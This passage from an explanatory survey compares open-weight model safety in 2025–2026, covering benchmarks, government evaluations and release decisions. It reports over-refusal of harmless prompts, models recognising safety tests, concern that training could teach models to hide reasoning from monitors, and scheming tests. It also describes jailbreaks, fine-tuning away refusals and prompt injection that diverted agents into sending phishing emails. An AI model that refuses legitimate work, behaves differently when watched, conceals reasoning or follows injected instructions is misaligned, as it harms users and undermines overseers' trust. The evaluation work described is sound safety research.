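4. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
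5. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policy.

The fourth step resembles the context distillation Meta used for Llama 2, but here the model also learns the reasons for an answer. In principle, this should help it answer harmless questions that contain alarming words, because it can consider what the person wants before answering. Further fine-tuning can still undo this training.

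DeepSeek penalised harmful content in R1's reasoning, while OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss. OpenAI feared that a model penalised for harmful reasoning might learn to hide it, which would make the visible reasoning useless for monitoring. As a result, the reasoning of gpt-oss may contain material that the final answer would leave out, so OpenAI advised developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

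### The worst-case fine-tuning test

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI criticized earlier developers for testing how often their released models refused harmful requests, because a determined attacker would modify the model first. OpenAI therefore trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

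OpenAI compared the results with the High capability threshold in its internal safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the threshold, so it used a version of o3 without refusals as one point of comparison. The others were three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1 as updated in May, Kimi K2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3.

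The copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained not to refuse complied with almost every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The biology copy still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

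In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3, and the extra training made little difference. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web access. This is less reassuring than OpenAI's own result, which put the model below o3. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also gave feedback on the work. These reviewers could criticise the test, but OpenAI decided which advice to follow and whether to release the model.

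OpenAI did not retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. However, a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and it did not try putting the filtered documents back.

### DeepSeek V3.2 and the missing tests

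DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) claims performance comparable to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. DeepSeek trained reasoning, tool use and what it calls human alignment together in one stage of reinforcement learning, partly because models trained in successive stages tend to forget what they learned earlier. With R1, it had left training on preferences to the end.

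In principle this could make safety tuning more robust, but DeepSeek reported no results showing whether it did. It also released an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning data and left out the alignment data. Speciale was the strongest reasoner in the release, and DeepSeek compared its reasoning with that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Shakeel Hashim objected that week in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that V3.2's documentation did not mention any safety testing before release. He thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that some later model would be, and that a developer who does not test cannot know when its models have become dangerous. He also argued that apparent negligence in China gives American companies an excuse to cut corners too.

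Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them. A September report in the *South China Morning Post* gave this some support, citing an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek evaluated its models internally for severe risks. If that is right, the company may have known more about V3.2 than it disclosed. A developer can still use private tests to stop a bad release, but unpublished results do not help a hosting company decide which filters to add, and outsiders cannot judge how careful the tests were.

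### Whether one more open model adds much risk

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss posed little marginal risk, meaning it added little to what people could already do with other models. It gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little about an open-weight model after release. But a developer that cannot correct a mistake arguably has more reason to care about the total risk as well.

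The argument is strong for a single decision, though. When anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one does very little to protect people, as with the full GPT-2 in November 2019. Releasing a well-tested model may reduce accidents if companies choose it over one on which jailbreaks succeed 86% of the time.

The argument requires the existing models to be comparable to gpt-oss-120b, and test scores are only part of that comparison. R1 and Kimi K2 are so large that they need a server with several expensive processors, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one. Even if it contains no more biological knowledge than they do, more people can run it and afford to retrain it. OpenAI conceded that it had treated scores as the only factor and that ease of use might matter too.

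A series of such decisions is harder to defend, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Let c_n stand for the harm that the most dangerous open model makes possible after the nth release. The marginal risk of that release is c_n − c_(n−1), and over the whole series

c_n − c_0 = (c_1 − c_0) + (c_2 − c_1) + … + (c_n − c_(n−1))

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a scale where serious danger begins at 60, and developers release a model only if it adds no more than 4 points. Five releases that each add 4 points would bring the total to 60, even though every developer followed the rule. The baseline cannot come down again because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

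The baseline rose quickly in 2025. In January R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. By August gpt-oss-120b, with less than a fifth of R1's parameters, scored 80.1% at its highest reasoning setting (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). These scores do not measure danger, but they give an idea of how quickly open-weight models improved. The baseline had already risen before OpenAI finished its comparison, because Kimi K2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

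OpenAI warned that a series of releases could make open models dangerous without any single large jump, and said that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. It considered both in its own decision, judging that the altered gpt-oss was below the High threshold. It expected that even small open models might cross that threshold if progress continued, and that safe release would then require new methods.

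V3.2 shows why that second check matters. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology. DeepSeek based its claim that V3.2 matched GPT-5 on reasoning, coding and tool use, so the claim does not establish that V3.2 was equally capable in biology. But a developer that compared its next model only with V3.2 could call the added risk small even if no one had published an assessment of how dangerous V3.2 was.

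An absolute limit also works poorly if only one developer keeps to it, because that developer gives up the benefits of release and barely changes what attackers can download. The limit would protect people only if most of the leading developers kept to it, and they could check on one another only if they published their tests.

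## 2025 and 2026: model families compared on the same safety tests

The developers' own reports could not show which open-weight family was safest. DeepSeek wrote its own questions for R1, Zhipu gave GLM-4.5 a multiple-choice test, and Alibaba published no results on harmful requests for Qwen3. In late 2025 and early 2026, several outside groups put many of these models through the same tests. Their rankings match for some families but differ for others, partly because the groups counted different things as failures.

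### How Huawei tested 32 models

The broadest comparison, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), came from the Chinese technology company Huawei in January 2026. It covered 32 open-weight models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers ran the models on their own computers, so no hosting company's filters affected the results.

The harmful prompts came from five public collections: AdvBench (520 prompts), the unsafe part of XSTest (200), HarmBench (200), SorryBench (9,236) and StrongREJECT (11,573). Many prompts in the last two already contained jailbreaks. The researchers ran all the prompts as written, then repeated them in four attack settings meant to make the models comply.

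Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard classified every response nine times, and the majority label was final. If a model wrote out its reasoning, both the reasoning and the answer had to be safe for the response to count as safe. The attack success rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of unsafe prompts.

To rank the models, the researchers took each model's worst result on each collection and averaged the five:

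score = (1/5) Σ_d max_s ASR(d, s)

Here *d* is a collection of prompts, *s* is a setting and ASR is the attack success rate. If a model failed on 2% of a collection as written and on 60% in the worst setting, 60% went into its average.

This formula gives the small collections a lot of influence, with one XSTest prompt counting almost 58 times as much as one StrongREJECT prompt. It also penalizes models that can answer with or without written reasoning, because the researchers tested them both ways and kept the worse result. That is reasonable if an attacker can choose the mode, but it gives these models about twice as many chances to get a bad score.

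### The safest and least safe families

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest attack success rate, followed by the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and then gpt-oss-120b. Google's Gemma 3 was the third-safest family, and its 27-billion-parameter model ranked in the top five without writing out any reasoning. The least safe families were ByteDance's Seed-OSS, the distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 and an older Mistral model.

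In one comparison, Seed-OSS's attack success rate rose from 0.6% on plain requests to 96.5% under different attack settings. A company that had tested only plain requests would have thought it was one of the safest models available.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about a written safety policy, and this seems to have helped. In the strongest setting, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe responses to AdvBench when it reasoned first, but 35.2% of its responses were unsafe when the researchers made it skip the reasoning. Across all the models, those that reasoned had an average unsafe response rate 5.8 percentage points lower in this setting.

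Reasoning was less helpful on SorryBench without the added attacks. Four models that could run with or without reasoning gave unsafe responses an average of 9.3% of the time without it and 16.3% with it. With reasoning, 10.8% of their final answers were unsafe, so most of the increase came from requiring the reasoning to be safe too.

Some developers' models became much safer within a year or two. Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, and an updated 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 from July were much safer than the original Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues report that Mistral's 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, from December 2025, had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than that of an updated Mistral 7B Instruct, but they don't specify whether they mean percentage points. They suggest that Alibaba had put more effort into safety, which is plausible, but test scores alone can't establish why a model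 improved.

Newer models were not always safer. Seed-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu 7B, all released in mid-2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had released in July 2024. The three newer models could answer with or without reasoning, while Llama had only one mode, so the scoring may have widened the gap. But openPangu is Huawei's own model, and the company had no obvious reason to understate its safety.

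### Size and distillation

Li and colleagues found no general link between a model's size and its safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger models did worse in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled R1 families.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory found the opposite for Qwen3 in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. Attack success rates on HarmBench fell with model size, from 26.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 22.5% for the 14-billion one and 19.0% for the 32-billion one.

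One reason for this disagreement may be that the apparent effect of size can depend on how the tester runs the model. In the Huawei figures for SorryBench without the added attacks, Qwen3 32B had a higher rate than Qwen3 8B when both reasoned (21.9% against 15.6%), but a slightly lower one when neither did (7.0% against 8.8%).

The distilled R1 models generally did worse than the models they came from. The difference was starkest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama version. In one of the milder attack settings, its attack success rate on AdvBench was 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The comparison is slightly inexact because DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Still, the result fits Qi and colleagues' earlier work on fine-tuning.

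Distillation did not always make models less safe. Qwen3 8B gave unsafe responses to 16.1% of SorryBench prompts in a milder setting, compared with 9.0% for the version distilled from R1. In the strongest setting, the rates were nearly equal, at 36.5% and 37.3%. Learning to reason from R1 may help a model detect some attacks, but it doesn't replace safety tuning.

Li and colleagues also tested eight commercial services, including DeepSeek's service for V3.2, which it had released without publishing any safety results. V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of AdvBench prompts as written and 59.6% under attack. Keeping the weights private did not guarantee resistance, since Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro went from 1.5% to 75.8%, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed below 4% and GPT-5.2 at 0.2%.

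### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST summarised the results.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, the May update of R1 (R1-0528), complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails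 and gave away login details.

The government had a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But DeepSeek's own tests had also found that most jailbreaks worked on R1 when it ran without the controls used in DeepSeek's service. The two tests used different prompts and slightly different versions of the model, but DeepSeek had more reason than the government to want the model to do well.

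Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service. CAISI's result therefore applies to private copies, which lack the service's controls. The 8% figure for the American models combines closed models with gpt-oss, so it does not show how gpt-oss did by itself.

DeepSeek's results do not apply to every Chinese developer. Qwen3-Next was near the top of Huawei's ranking, and in a 2026 assessment CAISI judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

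### Cisco's test of longer conversations

In November 2025 the American technology company Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a test of eight open-weight models. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also had another model attack it over the course of a conversation. A language model judged whether each attack had worked.

| Model | Attack success, single prompt | Attack success, conversation |
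|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

Cisco ran the tests with one of the AI security products it sells, and it advises organisations in the report to consider "advanced AI security solutions", so it has a reason to emphasise how badly the models did. It states that attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often over a conversation as with a single prompt, but the report's table gives a range of about 1.7 to 8.5. Cisco has less of an obvious reason to favour one developer over another, so its ranking is probably more trustworthy than its general warnings about the models.

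Chang and colleagues attribute the models' different results to the developers' priorities. They point out that Google stressed safety when it released Gemma 3, whereas Meta expected other developers to add their own safeguards. These priorities may partly explain the results, but Gemma 3 1B was also by far the smallest model tested. A model that loses track of a long conversation may be harder to lead towards a harmful answer, and any harmful answer it writes may be less useful.

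### Why the rankings agree only in part

Huawei and Cisco both found gpt-oss-20b relatively hard to attack and the older Mistral models easy to attack. These results are fairly convincing because the two companies used different prompts, attacks and judges.

GLM-4.5-Air did worse than Llama 3.1 8B in Huawei's test but much better than Llama 3.3 70B in Cisco's. The tests compared it with different Llama models, and Huawei found that Llama models got less safe as they got larger. The tests also used different attacks. A model can resist gradual persuasion and still fail when someone interferes with its input in another way, as anyone running the weights can.

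In Cisco's test, single prompts succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and conversations succeeded 64.2% of the time. Some of this difference may come from models having more chances to fail in a conversation, in addition to any difficulty they have staying cautious through a long one. If every turn were an independent attempt with a 13.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in seven turns would be about 63%. Real turns are not independent, though, and repeating a prompt that a model reliably refuses won't make it work.

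A test of direct requests can hide all these differences. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, refused every direct harmful request in the test, but attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

A safety test is therefore more useful for choosing a model when it resembles the intended use. Cisco's conversations are relevant to a public chatbot, and Huawei's worst-case scores are more relevant to a service that gives users unusual control over the model's input. CAISI's agent test matters most for a product that reads emails or web pages written by strangers.

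### A low attack success rate is not the same as low risk

An attack success rate counts unsafe responses without measuring how much damage they could do. A fake restaurant review and a workable plan for a serious crime can each count as one failure. The rate also does not show whether an answer gives a person anything they couldn't find with a search engine. Measuring that requires tests of what a model can do, such as OpenAI's biology and hacking tests on gpt-oss.

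Compliance rates don't measure how much a model's answers would help a criminal. A much stronger model that rarely complies may be far more useful when it does than a weak model that complies often. The rates also apply only to the model as tested. Further training can remove gpt-oss's refusals, so its place at the top of Huawei's ranking is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with the weights.

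These rates also don't cover harmless requests. Huawei's score, for example, leaves out XSTest's safe prompts. Li, Teng and colleagues tested both safe and unsafe prompts. Attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-20b on only 3.3% of HarmBench prompts, but its balanced score on XSTest was 54.4 out of 100. This score averages the results on safe and unsafe prompts, so a model that refused everything would get 50. If gpt-oss-20b refused every unsafe prompt, it answered only about 9% of the safe ones.

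That is an extreme result for a widely used model, so it is worth checking whether the way the researchers ran gpt-oss contributed to it. Even so, the result suggests that the safest model in Huawei's ranking may rank first partly because it refuses harmless requests, as Llama 2-Chat did on XSTest in 2023.

Safety does not seem to require the extra refusals. The Shanghai researchers trained gpt-oss-20b further so that its internal representations of actions matched human moral judgements more closely. Its XSTest score rose to 89.0, and attack success on HarmBench fell to 1.3%. However, the same method made the Qwen3 models refuse more harmless prompts.

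### Automated judges make mistakes

All these comparisons depend on automated judges because people can't read millions of answers. Li and colleagues found that one judge, Qwen3Guard, sometimes labelled reasoning as unsafe only because it discussed a harmful request. In one example, gpt-oss-20b refused to explain how to spread fake news, and the judge labelled the response safe about 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%.

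Taking the majority of nine votes corrects most occasional errors like this. If each vote independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But voting makes a consistent bias worse. If the judge misreads a certain kind of reasoning 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 73% of the time. The bias would mainly hurt models that discuss a request at length before refusing it.

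Alibaba made both the judge and the Qwen models, so they may reflect the same definition of what is unsafe. This could have helped Qwen3-Next, but it can't fully explain the result because the older Qwen models did much worse under the same judge.

The choice of judge can also decide whether researchers find an effect. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 35 open-weight models for harmful help and compared the original requests with four versions that added context. Of the 140 comparisons, a simple program that looked for refusal phrases found a significant change in one, while a language model acting as judge found significant changes in 21. A model can comply without using any telltale phrase, or apologise first and then do what the user asked.

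Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have produced false positives and false negatives. A difference of a few points between two models in any of these studies may therefore mean very little. The gap between 94% and 8% in CAISI's evaluation is much too large to come from ordinary judging errors.

### Some models recognise that they are being tested

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way in ordinary use. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that several leading models could often detect when they were being tested. The laboratory had adapted a test developed by Anthropic, placing the models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation.

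The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising the test, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's closed Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so a low score does not necessarily indicate honesty.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, though the article describes these models as doing both. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of test recognition and its effects across open-weight models, and only one of the 15 correlations between measures was significant. They concluded that no single score for recognising tests reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in use.

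In another experiment, 37 open-weight models sorted conversations into tests and real use, and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 in an earlier study. Within a family, instruction tuning raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, and a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07 on average.

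*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a clearer link between size and evaluation awareness in 15 models ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It measured whether the models' internal activity distinguished tests from real use, whereas the sorting task measured what the models could report. Larger models may represent this difference internally without using it when asked.

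Some of this apparent recognition is probably just sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used a dataset that separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. Several models that had seemed good at spotting tests did no better than chance, apparently because they had learned to identify tests by their resemblance to exam questions.

On average, the 35 models complied with 18.0% of the original harmful requests. They complied with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and with 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both statements made the models more cautious, so there is no sign here that they behaved better on average when they thought they were being tested.

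The effect could be larger in stronger models or in tests of agents. These experiments mostly used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.6 belongs to a family whose first model had a trillion. Testers can reduce the problem by making prompts resemble ordinary use and by checking whether a model's behaviour changes when they alter the format.

### How outside groups rated the companies

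Safety tests measure how a finished model behaves but reveal little about how carefully the developer made it. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM, which releases open-weight models, scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their use of computing power and what happened after release.

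The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts assigned the grades, using evidence available by 3 June. The grades below are for companies that have released open-weight models.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Current harms, summer 2026 |
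|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− |
| Z.AI | D | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Mistral came last in the summer index, with an F in five areas and a D− in the sixth, information sharing. The index criticised the company for having no published safety framework, for weak results on safety benchmarks and for leaders who consistently played down severe risks. These grades are consistent with Huawei's finding that Ministral 3 was much safer than an older Mistral model, because a company can improve its models' refusals a great deal without publishing a plan for dangerous capabilities or catching up with its competitors.

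The current harms column is the closest to a model test because it draws on several safety benchmarks. Z.AI and Alibaba did better than Meta in this column, but Meta ranked above them overall, partly because it had published a safety framework and they had not. The column also covers privacy, watermarking, military use and whether companies prevent fine-tuning from disabling safeguards. No open-weight developer has shown that it can reliably prevent this, so releasing weights probably lowers a company's grade.

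The index relies mainly on public evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey. Whether a company answered the survey also affects its grade. So does whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be safe, which means the grades to some extent measure agreement with the institute's views.

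DeepSeek received an F for risk assessment. The *South China Morning Post* had reported that the company tested its models privately, but any such tests could not improve its grade.

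## Summer 2026: open-weight models close to the frontier

Weak refusals matter more in more capable models. In June and July 2026 two Chinese developers released open-weight models that were only months behind the best closed ones, and American officials began to consider restricting such models.

### How far behind the closed models they were

Evaluators usually express the distance as a lag in time:

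lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that did about as well

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January. Epoch AI measured the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, so open models had not gained ground on this index.

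In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For hacking alone, the institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

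UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The second was a simulated company network that the model had to attack from start to finish by itself. The attack on one such network involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

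DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks. On the 32-step network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking. The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than open-weight models in general.

UK AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The networks also lack active defenders, and a model may get stuck because it plans badly rather than because it can't hack. The institute warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April.

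The measured lag can depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can train towards a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data. However, according to the analysis, private tests could overstate the gap, because testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that host them poorly.

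The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone who can tolerate many failed attempts may be better off with a weaker model at that price.

### What GLM-5.2 could do

Z.AI gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights three days later under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters, or 1.51 terabytes.

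CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
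| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known browser flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

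The mathematics and science tests barely separate the models because they all score close to the maximum. PortBench, the only private test in the table, shows a much wider gap. Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, similarly places the model's hacking ability in the same range as that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but with lower reliability. On open-ended research problems, GLM-5.2 made some relevant progress but solved none.

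### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks, and it refused none of them, though each required it to use tools to develop an attack on a software flaw step by step.

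GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. It did better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 published attacks of this kind succeeded. It also withstood more attempts by an automated attacker than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models did.

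CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, and tested the safeguards of the American models with their developers' filters switched on. This fairly compares what the public can get from each model, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from training. CAISI also did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Models modified this way are easy to find, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual search term for them.

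The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on dual-use biology tasks, which could serve good or bad ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

SaferAI and CAISI probably got different results largely because they framed their requests differently. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse people who state a bad purpose, but a criminal can leave the purpose out. However, a model that refused all work on software attacks would also be of little use to people who fix software, because they often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will repair it.

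Z.AI had helped Concordia AI write a general framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, but published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch about SaferAI's findings.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for building web pages and interfaces. The Wire China describes this as a first for a Chinese model. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

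The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together before its weights came out. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 earlier in the month, so a difference of two or three points on this test probably means little. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, which gives an attacker control of the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

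On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten tries. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

These results were preliminary, and the institutes based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the closed models' filters to measure those models' maximum ability. With those filters on, an ordinary customer would get much less help with an attack, whereas anyone running K3's weights could use all of the ability the institutes measured. For a criminal without special access, the practical gap between K3 and the closed models may therefore have been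 smaller than the difference in their scores.

### Inkling and Meta's Muse models

Thinking Machines also released Inkling in July, but published a much fuller account of how it made that decision. It ran its own tests for harmful knowledge and behaviour, and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

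Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI had made the same marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, but Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, for example because it was easy to customise. The argument still depends on the baseline set by existing models, which GLM-5.2 had raised a month earlier.

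For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes a staged release. A developer could begin with monitored access through an API, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers or give the model to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. This would let the developer close accounts or withdraw the model at any point before publishing the weights. OpenAI had staged GPT-2 by size, and each step released weights that it could not take back. Inkling went through little of this process in public, because its weights and its hosted version became available on the same day.

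Thinking Machines acknowledges that while defenders learn by working with capable models, every expansion of access under the plan also admits more people who might misuse them. The stages would also have to be short, because a long monitored stage will protect very little if other developers publish equally capable weights within four to seven months.

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, but in April 2026 it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to it as an example of an open-weight model that can run on a personal device. OpenAI and Google already offered both closed and open-weight models, the latter being gpt-oss and Gemma.

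This arrangement lets a company keep filters and account bans on its most capable model while others can still study and adapt a weaker one. It also protects what the company sells, so Meta's choice is not good evidence that it had become more worried about misuse.

### The July letter and the attack on Hugging Face

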